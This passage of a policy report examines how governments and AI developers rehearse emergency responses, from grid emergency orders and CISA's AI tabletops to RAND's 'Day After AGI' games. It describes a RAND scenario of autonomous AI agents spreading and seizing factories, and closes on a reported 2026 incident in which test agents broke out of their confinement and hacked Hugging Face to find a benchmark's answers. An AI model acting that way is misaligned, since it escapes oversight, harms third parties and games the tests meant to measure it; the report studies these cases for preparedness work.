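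A better order would state the result the government wants and let the operators choose how to achieve it. It could also borrow a safeguard from NERC's standards, which require a utility to follow a reliability coordinator's instruction unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe, damaging to equipment or illegal, and to tell the coordinator if it cannot comply. The legal protection in section 215A would be of little help to a utility that lost a large transformer by obeying an unworkable order, because replacing one can take a year or more.

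Consultation is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it takes time. The remedy is to do most of it in advance by writing order templates, which leave blanks for details such as the place, the facilities to protect and the duration. Paul Stockton, a former US assistant secretary of defense, proposed this in a 2018 study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. He considered orders for three stages of an attack:

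- When an attack seems imminent, the Secretary could order precautions such as postponing maintenance and running extra generators.
- During an attack, an order could direct utilities to disconnect some customers in order to save the rest of the grid.
- Afterwards, an order could set priorities for restoring power.

With a template order, lawyers can settle the wording and engineers can object to unsafe instructions months before anyone needs to issue it. An official writing an emergency order to an AI developer would similarly depend on the company's engineers to identify unsafe instructions.

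However, a template written in advance cannot show the Secretary which lines are still working during an emergency, so someone has to call the operators to fill in the blanks. Templates also go out of date as companies build lines and close power stations. An unforeseen attack may not fit any template, and officials in a hurry could be tempted to use the closest one. An exercise can expose these problems if the players have to complete a template with information from the control rooms and the operators then judge whether they could carry out the resulting order.

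### Delivering the order

An order has no effect until the operators receive it, and an attack on the grid can also take down telephones and the internet. Mobile masts and network equipment need electricity, and many have backup power for only a few hours. Utilities also need communications to restore power.

In 2017 participants in distributed play raised concerns about the resilience of communications, including emergency contact between utilities and reliability coordinators. The backup methods they discussed included two federal services that give emergency users priority on the public telephone networks. These services help when the networks are congested but not when they have failed. They also discussed high-frequency radio, which works without those networks, but both ends need the equipment and people who can operate it.

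Participants also asked what role the state and federal governments would play in a grid emergency, almost two years after Congress gave the Secretary the power to issue orders. Utility staff who do not know of that power may waste time checking whether an order is genuine and whether they have to obey it.

Communications were still a concern six years later. Daily Energy Insider reports that the 2023 executive tabletop led to recommendations on backup options for voice and data, and on better coordination between federal governments and industry in a large crisis. Participants met again the following March and agreed on the recommendations, and the E-ISAC began writing an action plan. Its chief executive, Manny Cancel, told reporters that several companies had already started putting the lessons into practice, but this is the organisers' own account.

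### Who pays

Obeying an order can be expensive because a company may have to run a costly power station or stop selling power to its usual customers. Under section 215A, if companies prudently incur substantial costs that they cannot recover through their normal rates or market prices, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must set up a way for them to recover the money. Under a separate rule, the owners or operators of critical defence facilities must bear the extra cost of orders that protect those facilities' power supply.

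A company therefore has to carry out the order before it knows how much money it will recover. Executives who are worried about the cost could be slower to act, even though the order is binding. The cost would also be hard to calculate if the attack had stopped the electricity markets, because there would be no current price against which to measure the company's losses. Participants in the 2023 tabletop touched on this problem when they recommended better operating arrangements for a prolonged disruption to energy markets.

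### GridEx VIII

Distributed play in the eighth exercise took place on 18 and 19 November 2025. The scenario involved a coordinated attack by a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario also included a sporting event, drones and military threats. NERC published its report on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

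Two of the recommendations bear directly on emergency orders. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports that NERC wanted reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council to communicate better so that they could keep coordinating in a large emergency. Where practicable, the Secretary must consult the council before issuing an order, but the coordinators know what the grid can withstand. If the two groups lose contact, the council's chief executives could approve a measure that the coordinators would have rejected.

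NERC also recommended that US and Canadian defence installations work with the industry to build a shared understanding of how much reliable electricity critical defence infrastructure needs. Protecting the power supply of such sites is one of the purposes of section 215A. In the naval base example, the operators would want to know whether the whole base needed power or only its command centre and docks, since the surviving line might be able to carry the smaller load. The base and the utility can work this out in advance and put the answer in a template. NERC was still asking for this a decade after the law passed, which suggests that at least some installations and utilities had not done it.

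Drones raise a different problem with authority. In one scenario described by Utility Dive, several drones targeted a nuclear power station's switchyard and a transformer station. Utilities can watch for drones but are reluctant to bring them down, because federal law treats drones like any other aircraft and the utilities could face penalties. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice-president, said utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late".

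The government has the legal power to issue an emergency order but needs the company's technical knowledge. When drones appear, the company's guards are on the spot but lack the power to act. Participants also found that agencies gave different guidance on which detection equipment was legal. NERC asked the two federal governments to identify technology that utilities could lawfully use and to clarify what help they would provide.

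A law passed in December 2025, a month after the exercise, gave state and local police more power to stop drones. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security company, told Utility Dive that this should make coordination with utilities more practical. A utility would still have to reach the police very quickly, while the drone was in the air.

### Real orders in the winter of 2026

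The Energy Department has much more experience with an older power, section 202(c) of the same act. It lets the Secretary order power stations to run and companies to supply electricity during a shortage or other emergency, without a declaration by the President. POWER's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that the department issued 20 such orders during Winter Storm Fern (23 January to 10 February 2026). Grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies in that time, two of them at the highest level, one step before deliberately cutting off customers.

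A review by FERC and NERC found that the grid performed well that winter. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (2026) lists extra supply from the emergency orders as one of five reasons, along with better preparation by power companies and new cold-weather standards. The review is reasonable evidence that the orders helped, but it is hard to say how much. NERC's president, Jim Robb, told Congress that the storm was milder than forecast and that closed schools and businesses reduced demand.

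These orders usually start with a request from a utility or grid operator, which specifies the power stations it wants to run and the limits it needs to exceed. People who know the system therefore supply much of the technical content, so the department does not have to guess what is safe. This supports the case for drafting section 215A orders with operators, although a storm is an easier test than an attack because forecasters see it coming days ahead and nobody is trying to cut the telephone lines.

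The department can also use section 202(c) without a request from the operator, as it did in May 2025 when it ordered a Michigan coal plant that was about to close to stay open. FERC did not approve a way to spread the plant's costs across customers in the region until that August, so the owner had to run the plant for almost three months before it knew how it would recover the money.

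## Government exercises with AI developers since 2024

When CISA first brought AI companies and federal agencies together for an exercise, in June 2024, the participants were still discussing what counts as an AI incident. In GridEx, by contrast, officials and utilities practise using a power that Congress has defined.

### CISA's first AI tabletop

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran the exercise on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours, and more than 50 specialists took part. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* puts the number of companies at 15. CISA called the exercise the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents.

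CISA named 13 of the companies. OpenAI was the only one whose main business is building frontier models, though Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia also develop models. Several of the others, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sell products that protect AI systems from attack. Google, Anthropic and Meta are not named, but the list ends with "other leading technology firms", so one or two of them may have taken part.

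The government participants came from the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Departments of Defense and Justice, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. These are the right agencies for a cyberattack, but CISA's list of participants does not include the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up to test advanced models. The officials who knew most about what the models could do may therefore have been absent.

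CISA did not release details of the three modules at first, but later published the scenario. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, its elements include an AI-assisted phishing campaign and an attack that tricks an employee into downloading a malicious generative AI model onto the company's systems. A model file can contain hidden code that runs when someone loads it, which could give the attackers access to the network.

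Part of the exercise was about definitions. Clayton Romans, associate director of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, told CyberScoop that an incident could mean a threat to an AI system or to another system created by an AI. He wanted to agree on a vocabulary with companies new to this work and introduce them to firms that CISA already knew.

A shared definition of "AI incident" can save time in an emergency because staff know when to report one. Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a customer is using the company's model to write malware. If she thinks an "AI incident" means a break-in at her own company, she will close the account without telling CISA. Romans's definition would not obviously prompt her to call CISA either, since nobody has attacked the company's model and the model did not create the systems now at risk.

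CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four main objectives for this exercise and the one that followed:

- Explore what information participants could share about a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.
- Examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages.
- Find weaknesses in the response plans of companies and government.
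- Assess what federal agencies, companies and foreign partners need from each other.

None of these has a number or a time limit, so nobody could have failed, which makes the event a rehearsal rather than a test. That is a reasonable way to run a first meeting between people who had not worked together.

### The second exercise and the Playbook

Scale AI hosted the second exercise in the San Francisco area in September 2024. The company supplies data for training and testing models and had taken part in the first exercise. CISA counts about 150 specialists across the two events, so the second had perhaps a hundred participants, or more if many people attended both.

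This time the participants tried out a written plan, CISA's draft playbook on how companies and government should cooperate in an AI incident. They included AI companies and critical infrastructure operators who were building AI into their own operations. Adding the operators was useful because an operator may be the first to notice that an AI system is misbehaving but may not know whether to call the company that sold it, the company that built the underlying model, or CISA.

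CISA published the result in January 2025, slightly later than planned. It had announced an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", but the final title is *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which describes the contents better. In outline, the arrangement works like this:

1. A company finds a vulnerability in an AI system, or an attack on one, and decides whether to tell CISA.
2. If it does, it follows the Playbook's guidance on how to share information that others can act on.
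3. CISA considers what to do with the information. The Playbook explains the actions that it may take.
4. CISA and its partners use what they have learned to make infrastructure operators more aware of the risk.

A few months earlier, players in Cyber Storm IX had complained that they did not know what the government would do with their reports. The explanation of CISA's possible actions should help, because company lawyers can read in advance where a report might go and so have fewer objections to settle during an attack.

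Sharing information under the Playbook is voluntary, so a company that waits a week breaks no rule, and CISA's own actions are ones it "may" take. Every function in CISA's announcement concerns the exchange of information. CISA does not mention named duty contacts at the companies, a time limit for either side or a procedure for restricting a model. Of the three times, the Playbook will probably shorten the time to contact when a company is contacting the government. It helps much less when an official spots the harm first and needs someone at the company to act.

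CISA promised to keep updating the Playbook. It says the exercises "helped refine" the text, but the finished version does not show which faults participants found in the draft or whether the final wording fixed them.

Legislators have since set reporting deadlines, which a voluntary scheme lacks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, signed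 in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

The European code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which could ease the worry about liability that slowed company staff in Cyber Storm IX. But all the deadlines are for companies to report to the authorities, and none limits how long a company may take to stop the harm. In the example of the hospitals at 2 a.m., the company could have left the attackers at work for three hours and still met even California's deadline with most of a day to spare.

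### When the model is the cause of the harm

CISA described the first scenario as a cybersecurity incident "involving an AI-enabled system", and a representative of the security company Palo Alto Networks said it simulated the compromise of a critical AI system. The AI in this scenario is something to defend. The harder case for an emergency arrangement is a deployed model that does damage without having been broken into, either because a user is using it to commit crimes or because it has acted in a way its developer did not intend.

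Different people have to act in the two cases. In the scenario with the malicious download, the victim has the model on its own machines. Its staff can disconnect the machines and delete the file, and they mainly need information from CISA, such as whether other companies have received the same file. If a criminal is using a commercial model to attack hospitals, only the developer or a cloud company that runs the model can block the criminal's access, so the government has to persuade or order one of these companies to act on behalf of people who may not be its customers.

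A company loses little by deleting malware from its own network, but a developer that withdraws a model cuts off every customer who depends on it, and some of those customers may be hospitals. The developer's executives will want to know how certain the government is and whether a narrower measure would be enough, such as blocking one group of accounts or switching off the model's ability to run code. Answering these questions delays the decision, and they do not arise in a scenario where every participant is trying to protect an AI system.

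A developer whose own product has caused the damage also has less to gain from openness than the victim of an attack, who usually wants help. The developer may face lawsuits and regulatory action, so its lawyers have more reason to delay calling the government.

The first scenario touched on misuse through its phishing campaign, since some AI system must have helped with the emails. A controller could have asked the players to find out which company's model the attackers were using and get the account closed. OpenAI attended and could have explained whom to call. CISA's objectives do not include this problem, although a facilitator may have raised it in discussion.

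CISA's scenarios suited its job of protecting infrastructure from attack. Attacks on AI systems are a real danger, and the two kinds of emergency can overlap, for instance if thieves copy a model and then use it. But a company that had practised both scenarios could still lack an agreed way to receive and carry out a request to restrict its own model.

### A comparison of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, compares how well prepared 24 countries are for risks from advanced AI, and its criteria include AI emergency exercises. The countries include the United States, Britain, France, China, Japan and Singapore. The assessors used public information to look for exercises, enforcement decisions and similar actions from January 2024 to the end of August 2026.

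They graded each country on 22 indicators, using the grades S (highest), A, B, C and D. A grade of S or A means "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the results for the indicators closest to emergency response.

| Indicator | Countries graded S or A, out of 24 | What they need to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI risks | 16 | Given an official body the task and published a risk report |
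| Response to AI incidents | About 10 | Made an emergency plan that covers AI, and either held an exercise or handled a real incident |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | 7 | Joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario |
| Incident reporting | 6 | Set up a channel and a legal duty to report, and dealt with actual incidents |
| Control over deployment | 5 | Suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system |

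(Each grade also has further conditions, which the table leaves out.)

Two-thirds of these countries have somebody watching for AI risks, but well under half have a response plan that they have used in an exercise or a real incident.

The cross-border indicator is more informative about exercises. A country must have joined a multinational exercise to get an S or an A for it, so at least seven of the 24 have done so. A few more may have, because a country that joined an exercise but had no agreement to share AI risk information and had issued no joint warnings would get only a B.

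The domestic indicator is harder to interpret because its grades cannot be used to count exercises. About ten countries have good grades, but any of them could have earned its grade by handling a real incident instead of holding an exercise. A country that holds an exercise like CISA's but has no emergency plan covering AI can get only a C. This seems a fair way to grade preparedness, since a real incident is a better test than a tabletop exercise.

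Neither indicator requires an AI developer to take part. For evidence of exercises, the assessors looked at reports from regional bodies such as APCERT, a network of national computer emergency teams in the Asia-Pacific region. A drill in which these teams warned each other about a criminal using AI to imitate voices would count as a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, even if no AI company took part. The figure of seven could therefore be correct even if none of those countries' governments had held an exercise with a developer. The criteria also do not cover whether anyone measured response times.

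According to the row on deployment, authorities in at least five countries have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. These real interventions are encouraging, but the criterion does not require speed or an emergency. A data-protection authority that banned a chatbot after a months-long investigation would meet it, and that would be little evidence of whether officials could get a dangerous model restricted overnight.

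In its recommendations, the World Internet Conference is more specific, proposing specialist contact points in each country, criteria for escalating an incident, response deadlines and exercises that involve several kinds of participant. It also points to Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization and several countries practised sharing information and moving staff during disease outbreaks. A country could get the top grade for cross-border exercises without any of the proposed contact points or deadlines, so the next edition would be more useful if the assessors checked for them.

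The World Internet Conference (2026), which produced the assessment, is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its founders include CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, and Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop AI models. China is one of the countries assessed. However, one of the project's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge, and the assessors published their criteria and declined to rank countries. The counts are probably sound as a rough guide. The judgement calls are most open to question, such as whether a cyber drill with one AI-written email in it "involved" an AI scenario.

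### Exercises that nobody has announced

The assessors recorded that a country had held no exercise if they found no evidence of one in the sources they searched. They warn that arrangements may exist that they could not find, and that governments differ in how much they publish. They chose the 24 countries partly because enough public information was available, so the results do not apply to more secretive states.

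Governments have good reasons to keep some exercises quiet. A realistic script about cutting off foreign attackers' access to an AI model would reveal what the intelligence agencies can detect and how long the company needs to respond. Companies may also insist on secrecy. The US Treasury's Hamilton series and the classified Ice Storm exercise are precedents.

Governments also have reasons to publicise an exercise. CISA's press release on the first AI tabletop exercise includes favourable quotes from people at ten companies, and a government that had held a large exercise with well-known developers would probably want similar publicity. The lack of public reports is therefore some evidence against a large unclassified exercise, but very little against a confidential afternoon tabletop for a dozen people.

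The assessors counted nothing after 31 August 2026, which excludes the exercise on frontier AI incidents that the Bank of England planned for December.

The word "exercise" can mislead anyone searching for examples, because governments also use it for tests of how AI behaves. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of an "international joint testing exercise" on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A network that includes government institutes from several countries runs such tests. Officials could learn from the results what kind of emergency to expect, but the tests do not show whether anyone could reach the developer during one.

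### China's emergency framework

According to Zhang and colleagues, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, at a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

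The framework is older than the interest in AI. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and officials have used them for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. A national standards committee known as TC260 has applied the same phases to companies that offer generative AI services. It issued a draft guide in December 2024 and the finished version in September 2025. The guide asks companies to do the following:

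1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Invest in emergency preparations before anything happens.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Watch continuously for signs of trouble. The committee recommends automated monitoring of what users put into a model and what comes out.
3. **Response and rescue.** Act quickly once they have identified an emergency.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Assess their own response afterwards.

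The committee sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The categories include tampering with a model, which is the kind of problem CISA's players practised, and cyberattacks generated by an AI. On paper, the Chinese guide therefore covers a model that causes harm as well as one that comes under attack. A common severity scale should also help if everybody uses it, since American players in Cyber Storm II struggled with four different scales.

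China may also have an advantage in contacting developers. Since August 2023, companies whose generative models could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release. An official who sees a registered model causing harm can therefore find out which company is responsible for the model. Registration does not ensure that anyone at that company will answer at night, or that the person who answers can switch the model off.

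Plans and registers do not show how people would perform. The World Internet Conference's assessors therefore treat emergency plans and exercises separately, and they do not accept that a rule has been applied just because it has been adopted. Zhang and colleagues consider China's emergency preparedness for AI underdeveloped. They find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems and pay less attention to catastrophes, and that much of the technical work needed to carry out the four phases remains to be done.

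Their own proposal is to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what precautions it will take if a model passes a set threshold. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework of this kind. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that require more safeguards and oversight. A model that crosses a "red line", for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can face restrictions on its development or release.

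A threshold like this could speed up decisions, because executives would have settled much of the argument beforehand. It resembles SIFMA's Fedwire rule for the bond market but is harder to apply, because experts can disagree about whether a model has made a weapon easier to build.

Zhang and colleagues compare safety policies to building codes that prevent fires, and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Their proposal therefore concentrates on the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. A joint crisis exercise mostly tests the third phase, the response after prevention has failed. Prevention deserves more effort if it works, but a country that relies on it still needs a way to respond when a developer's tests miss something.

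China would face a particular difficulty in that third phase because several of its leading developers, including DeepSeek, publish model weights, the files that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run a model. TC260's guide is addressed to companies that offer AI services. Such a company can monitor its own service and shut it down within minutes, but it cannot monitor or shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

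## Exercises run by researchers and by AI developers themselves

Researchers have spent more time than CISA on emergencies in which an AI system itself causes the harm. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the largest programme, which it calls the "Day After AGI" games. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, a RAND researcher involved in the games, counted 52 of them in about a year, based on nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

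### How the games work

RAND first used "The Day After" exercises to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the 1990s it adapted them to attacks on computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* reports that people from the telecommunications and information systems industries played alongside senior national security figures.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. A game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of one department but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has run it.

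1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the President.
3. The expert describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again.
4. The facilitator asks them to reassess their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

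Notetakers record which judgements the players' recommendations depended on, what capabilities the players wished they had, and which plans, or "playbooks", they thought someone should write. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. Smith and colleagues do not mention timing any decisions, and the games, like other tabletops, have no contact time to measure.

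RAND runs these games because it doubts that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. It expects policy to develop through crises, so it wants to find the gaps before one happens.

### The Societal Warfare games

Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven sessions of a scenario in which China conducts an information campaign in the United States that exploits anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers were among the players, who all acted as members of the Principals Committee.

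The players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond "within useful time frames", because protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. If someone set fire to a data centre's transformers during a week of demonstrations against job losses, the arsonist could be an angry former employee or someone a foreign agent recruited online. The President would leave a former employee to the police but might retaliate against China if the arsonist was a foreign recruit, so the committee would want to know which it was. Either way, the data centre's owner would need guards at its other sites that night.

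RAND recommends faster attribution (identifying who is behind an attack) and better information sharing between agencies. The games are good evidence that officials would hesitate without attribution, but they can't show how long attribution would take, because players had only the evidence in their briefings and could not collect more.

The games also exposed gaps between federal and state governments. State and local officials might face such a campaign first and have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND wants the government to name a lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. But all the roles were federal, and RAND lists no state officials among the players, so this finding mostly reflects what people in federal roles thought the states would lack. It is still credible, because states in Cyber Storm VIII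 said they didn't know what federal help to expect.

RAND recommends building partnerships with AI developers before a crisis, improving the government's view of frontier AI development, and writing playbooks for incidents. Public distrust could make such a partnership awkward. Players concluded that the hostile messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because they were convincing. A joint statement from a ministry and a developer might therefore reassure few of the people most likely to join the unrest. RAND suggests that companies make credible safety commitments, which would have to come well before the crisis.

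### Loss of control: the Robot Insurgency games

RAND ran its scenario on loss of control four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, 26 people in Los Angeles have died in a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems, and nobody knows who launched the attack. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

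Smith and colleagues published a breakdown of who played:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government leaders | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Attribution was again the main obstacle. Players who blamed China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Because these responses conflicted, they also looked for measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government and a company could agree on such measures in advance and use them without waiting for attribution.

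In all four runs, players wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a shutdown command might not work on a system the attacker already controlled. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became common.

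Players also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Many pointed out that most of the experts work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with AI developers. An alternative was a team inside government, which could start work without the developer's cooperation but might know much less about the model.

Every group's plan for the second turn required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems this coordination would depend on. Utility staff had raised a similar problem in GridEx.

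Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Some may have said a plan was missing only because they did not know about it, especially if it was classified. The doubts about shutting down machines deserve more weight, because they also came up in the fourth run, where all 11 players were current or former officials.

### Disputes over restricting a model

RAND also published *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, which covers three sessions with a scenario similar to the example of the hospitals at 2 a.m. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. One of the main disputes in the paper is over when such attacks become a national crisis instead of a routine problem.

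FlowGPT's developer also had public funding and the government's public support. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it properly. Officials in that position might delay restricting a model to avoid embarrassment, so they, as well as the company, could be reluctant to act.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints and made its weights available for download. The government lost the leverage it had in the first turn because, as with DeepSeek's models, nobody could shut down the copies that people had already downloaded.

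*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, based on another RAND scenario. A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Some players wanted to restrict AI models, while others preferred to concentrate on the people trying to get the weapons. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning. That seems reasonable, because restricting a model might hinder imitators but would not stop a virus that was already spreading.

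In the Two Moonshots scenario, China has announced a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims that it has already built AGI and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players over six runs needed to know whether the claim was true and wanted an agreed framework for dealing with AI companies. Players who thought that the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a response so fast that it would bypass normal government procedures. An exaggerated claim could therefore do a lot of damage if officials had no quick way to check it.

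### Players without the real authority

RAND's games are a quick way to find missing options and disputed roles. Each takes only two hours of a busy official's time, and analysts can see which problems recur when different people play the same scenario. The dispute over FlowGPT, for example, revealed a threshold that a government and a developer could settle before an emergency.

The games do not show whether companies would cooperate with the government. No one on the Principals Committee represents an AI developer. If a player proposes asking a robot manufacturer to shut down its machines, no one in the game can speak for the manufacturer. A real chief executive might demand a legal order, or explain that the shutdown would take two days. Girven lists industry leaders among past players, but an executive who plays the Secretary of Commerce is not making decisions for her own company.

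Former officials who play their old roles make the discussion more realistic. But they no longer have the authority of those roles, and they will not have to defend their advice to Congress or to the families of victims. If such a group recommends a drastic shutdown in a game, that is weak evidence that a real committee would do the same.

The players' requests for new capabilities also deserve somewhat less weight, since players in a game don't have to fund or build what they ask for. Smith and colleagues suggest that later runs would be a better test if players received some of the capabilities or draft playbooks that earlier groups had requested. If a group with a playbook still argued about who could order a shutdown, the playbook would need more work. The researchers would still have to call the real duty contacts to find out whether they answer.

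### What developers rehearse alone

A developer is better placed to test its own side of an arrangement. It can call its own duty desk at night, ask the executive who actually has the authority, and time how long its engineers take to block a test account everywhere the model runs.

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an article for the news site Axios, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for "a public and political revolt" after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. It could start with AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests or with a criminal misusing a model already on the market. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major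 event within six to 12 months.

The planning covered worst-case scenarios but focused "mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". The executives believed regulation could not pass at the time, and wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. They assumed Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly against AI. Curi does not describe the companies rehearsing how to reach a government agency or restrict a model.

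Some of this political work could affect emergency arrangements. One proposal, which has support in both parties and some in the industry, would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, though experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Such a law could settle who has the authority to order a shutdown. It would be little help in an attack before it passed, and briefing members of Congress does not tell analysts at CISA whom to contact.

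OpenAI confirmed to Axios that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios. A spokesperson said the company does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The description fits a tabletop exercise, but it is unclear from the statement whether senior executives take part, whether the company has ever timed a response, or whether the exercises concern a political revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies may do more technical preparation than they discuss with reporters.

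Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required "incident readiness exercises" as of May 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025). This commitment is useful, but outsiders also need to know what the exercises cover and whether the company fixes any problems they reveal.

Developers' safety frameworks also rely on testing models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and describes this as a real-time indicator of risk. The indicator would be real-time only if the intervals were very short. These tests, like the joint tests that government institutes run, do not rehearse an emergency response.

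### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, could organise joint exercises for AI developers, as SIFMA does for the securities industry. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), describes a voluntary agreement through which all six members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. It does not mention a joint crisis exercise.

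The agreement gives the forum a role similar to an ISAC's. During an attack, a criminal whom one developer has blocked can open an account with another, but a prompt warning from the first would let the others look for the same person. A joint exercise could measure how long the warning takes to reach someone at each company who can close an account. The exercise would still not include developers outside the forum, among them all the Chinese ones.

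Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster. The forum's members have an interest in keeping these arrangements voluntary, but the argument about speed is sensible. He presents the channels as a way to share information, much as CISA presents its Playbook, and not as a way to request restrictions on a model.

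The forum also wants clearer legal guidance. Before its members share security information, their lawyers have to consider export controls and, because the members compete with each other, antitrust law. Companies also want to know when the public could obtain information they have voluntarily given to an agency. In Cyber Storm II, similar doubts may have delayed a company that had a fix for a widespread attack. The six members could test for such delays simply by giving their lawyers the same draft warning and asking each how soon their company could send it.

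## How notification and decisions worked in the AI incidents of 2026

Three real incidents in 2026 tested how quickly AI developers and governments notify each other and act on what they learn. Because the incidents were unscripted, they also tested how quickly someone notices a problem, a stage that exercises usually skip. This stage accounted for most of the delay in two of the three incidents.

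### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and went looking for the answers online, although OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The report's timeline is detailed enough to place one of the company's decisions within a few hours.

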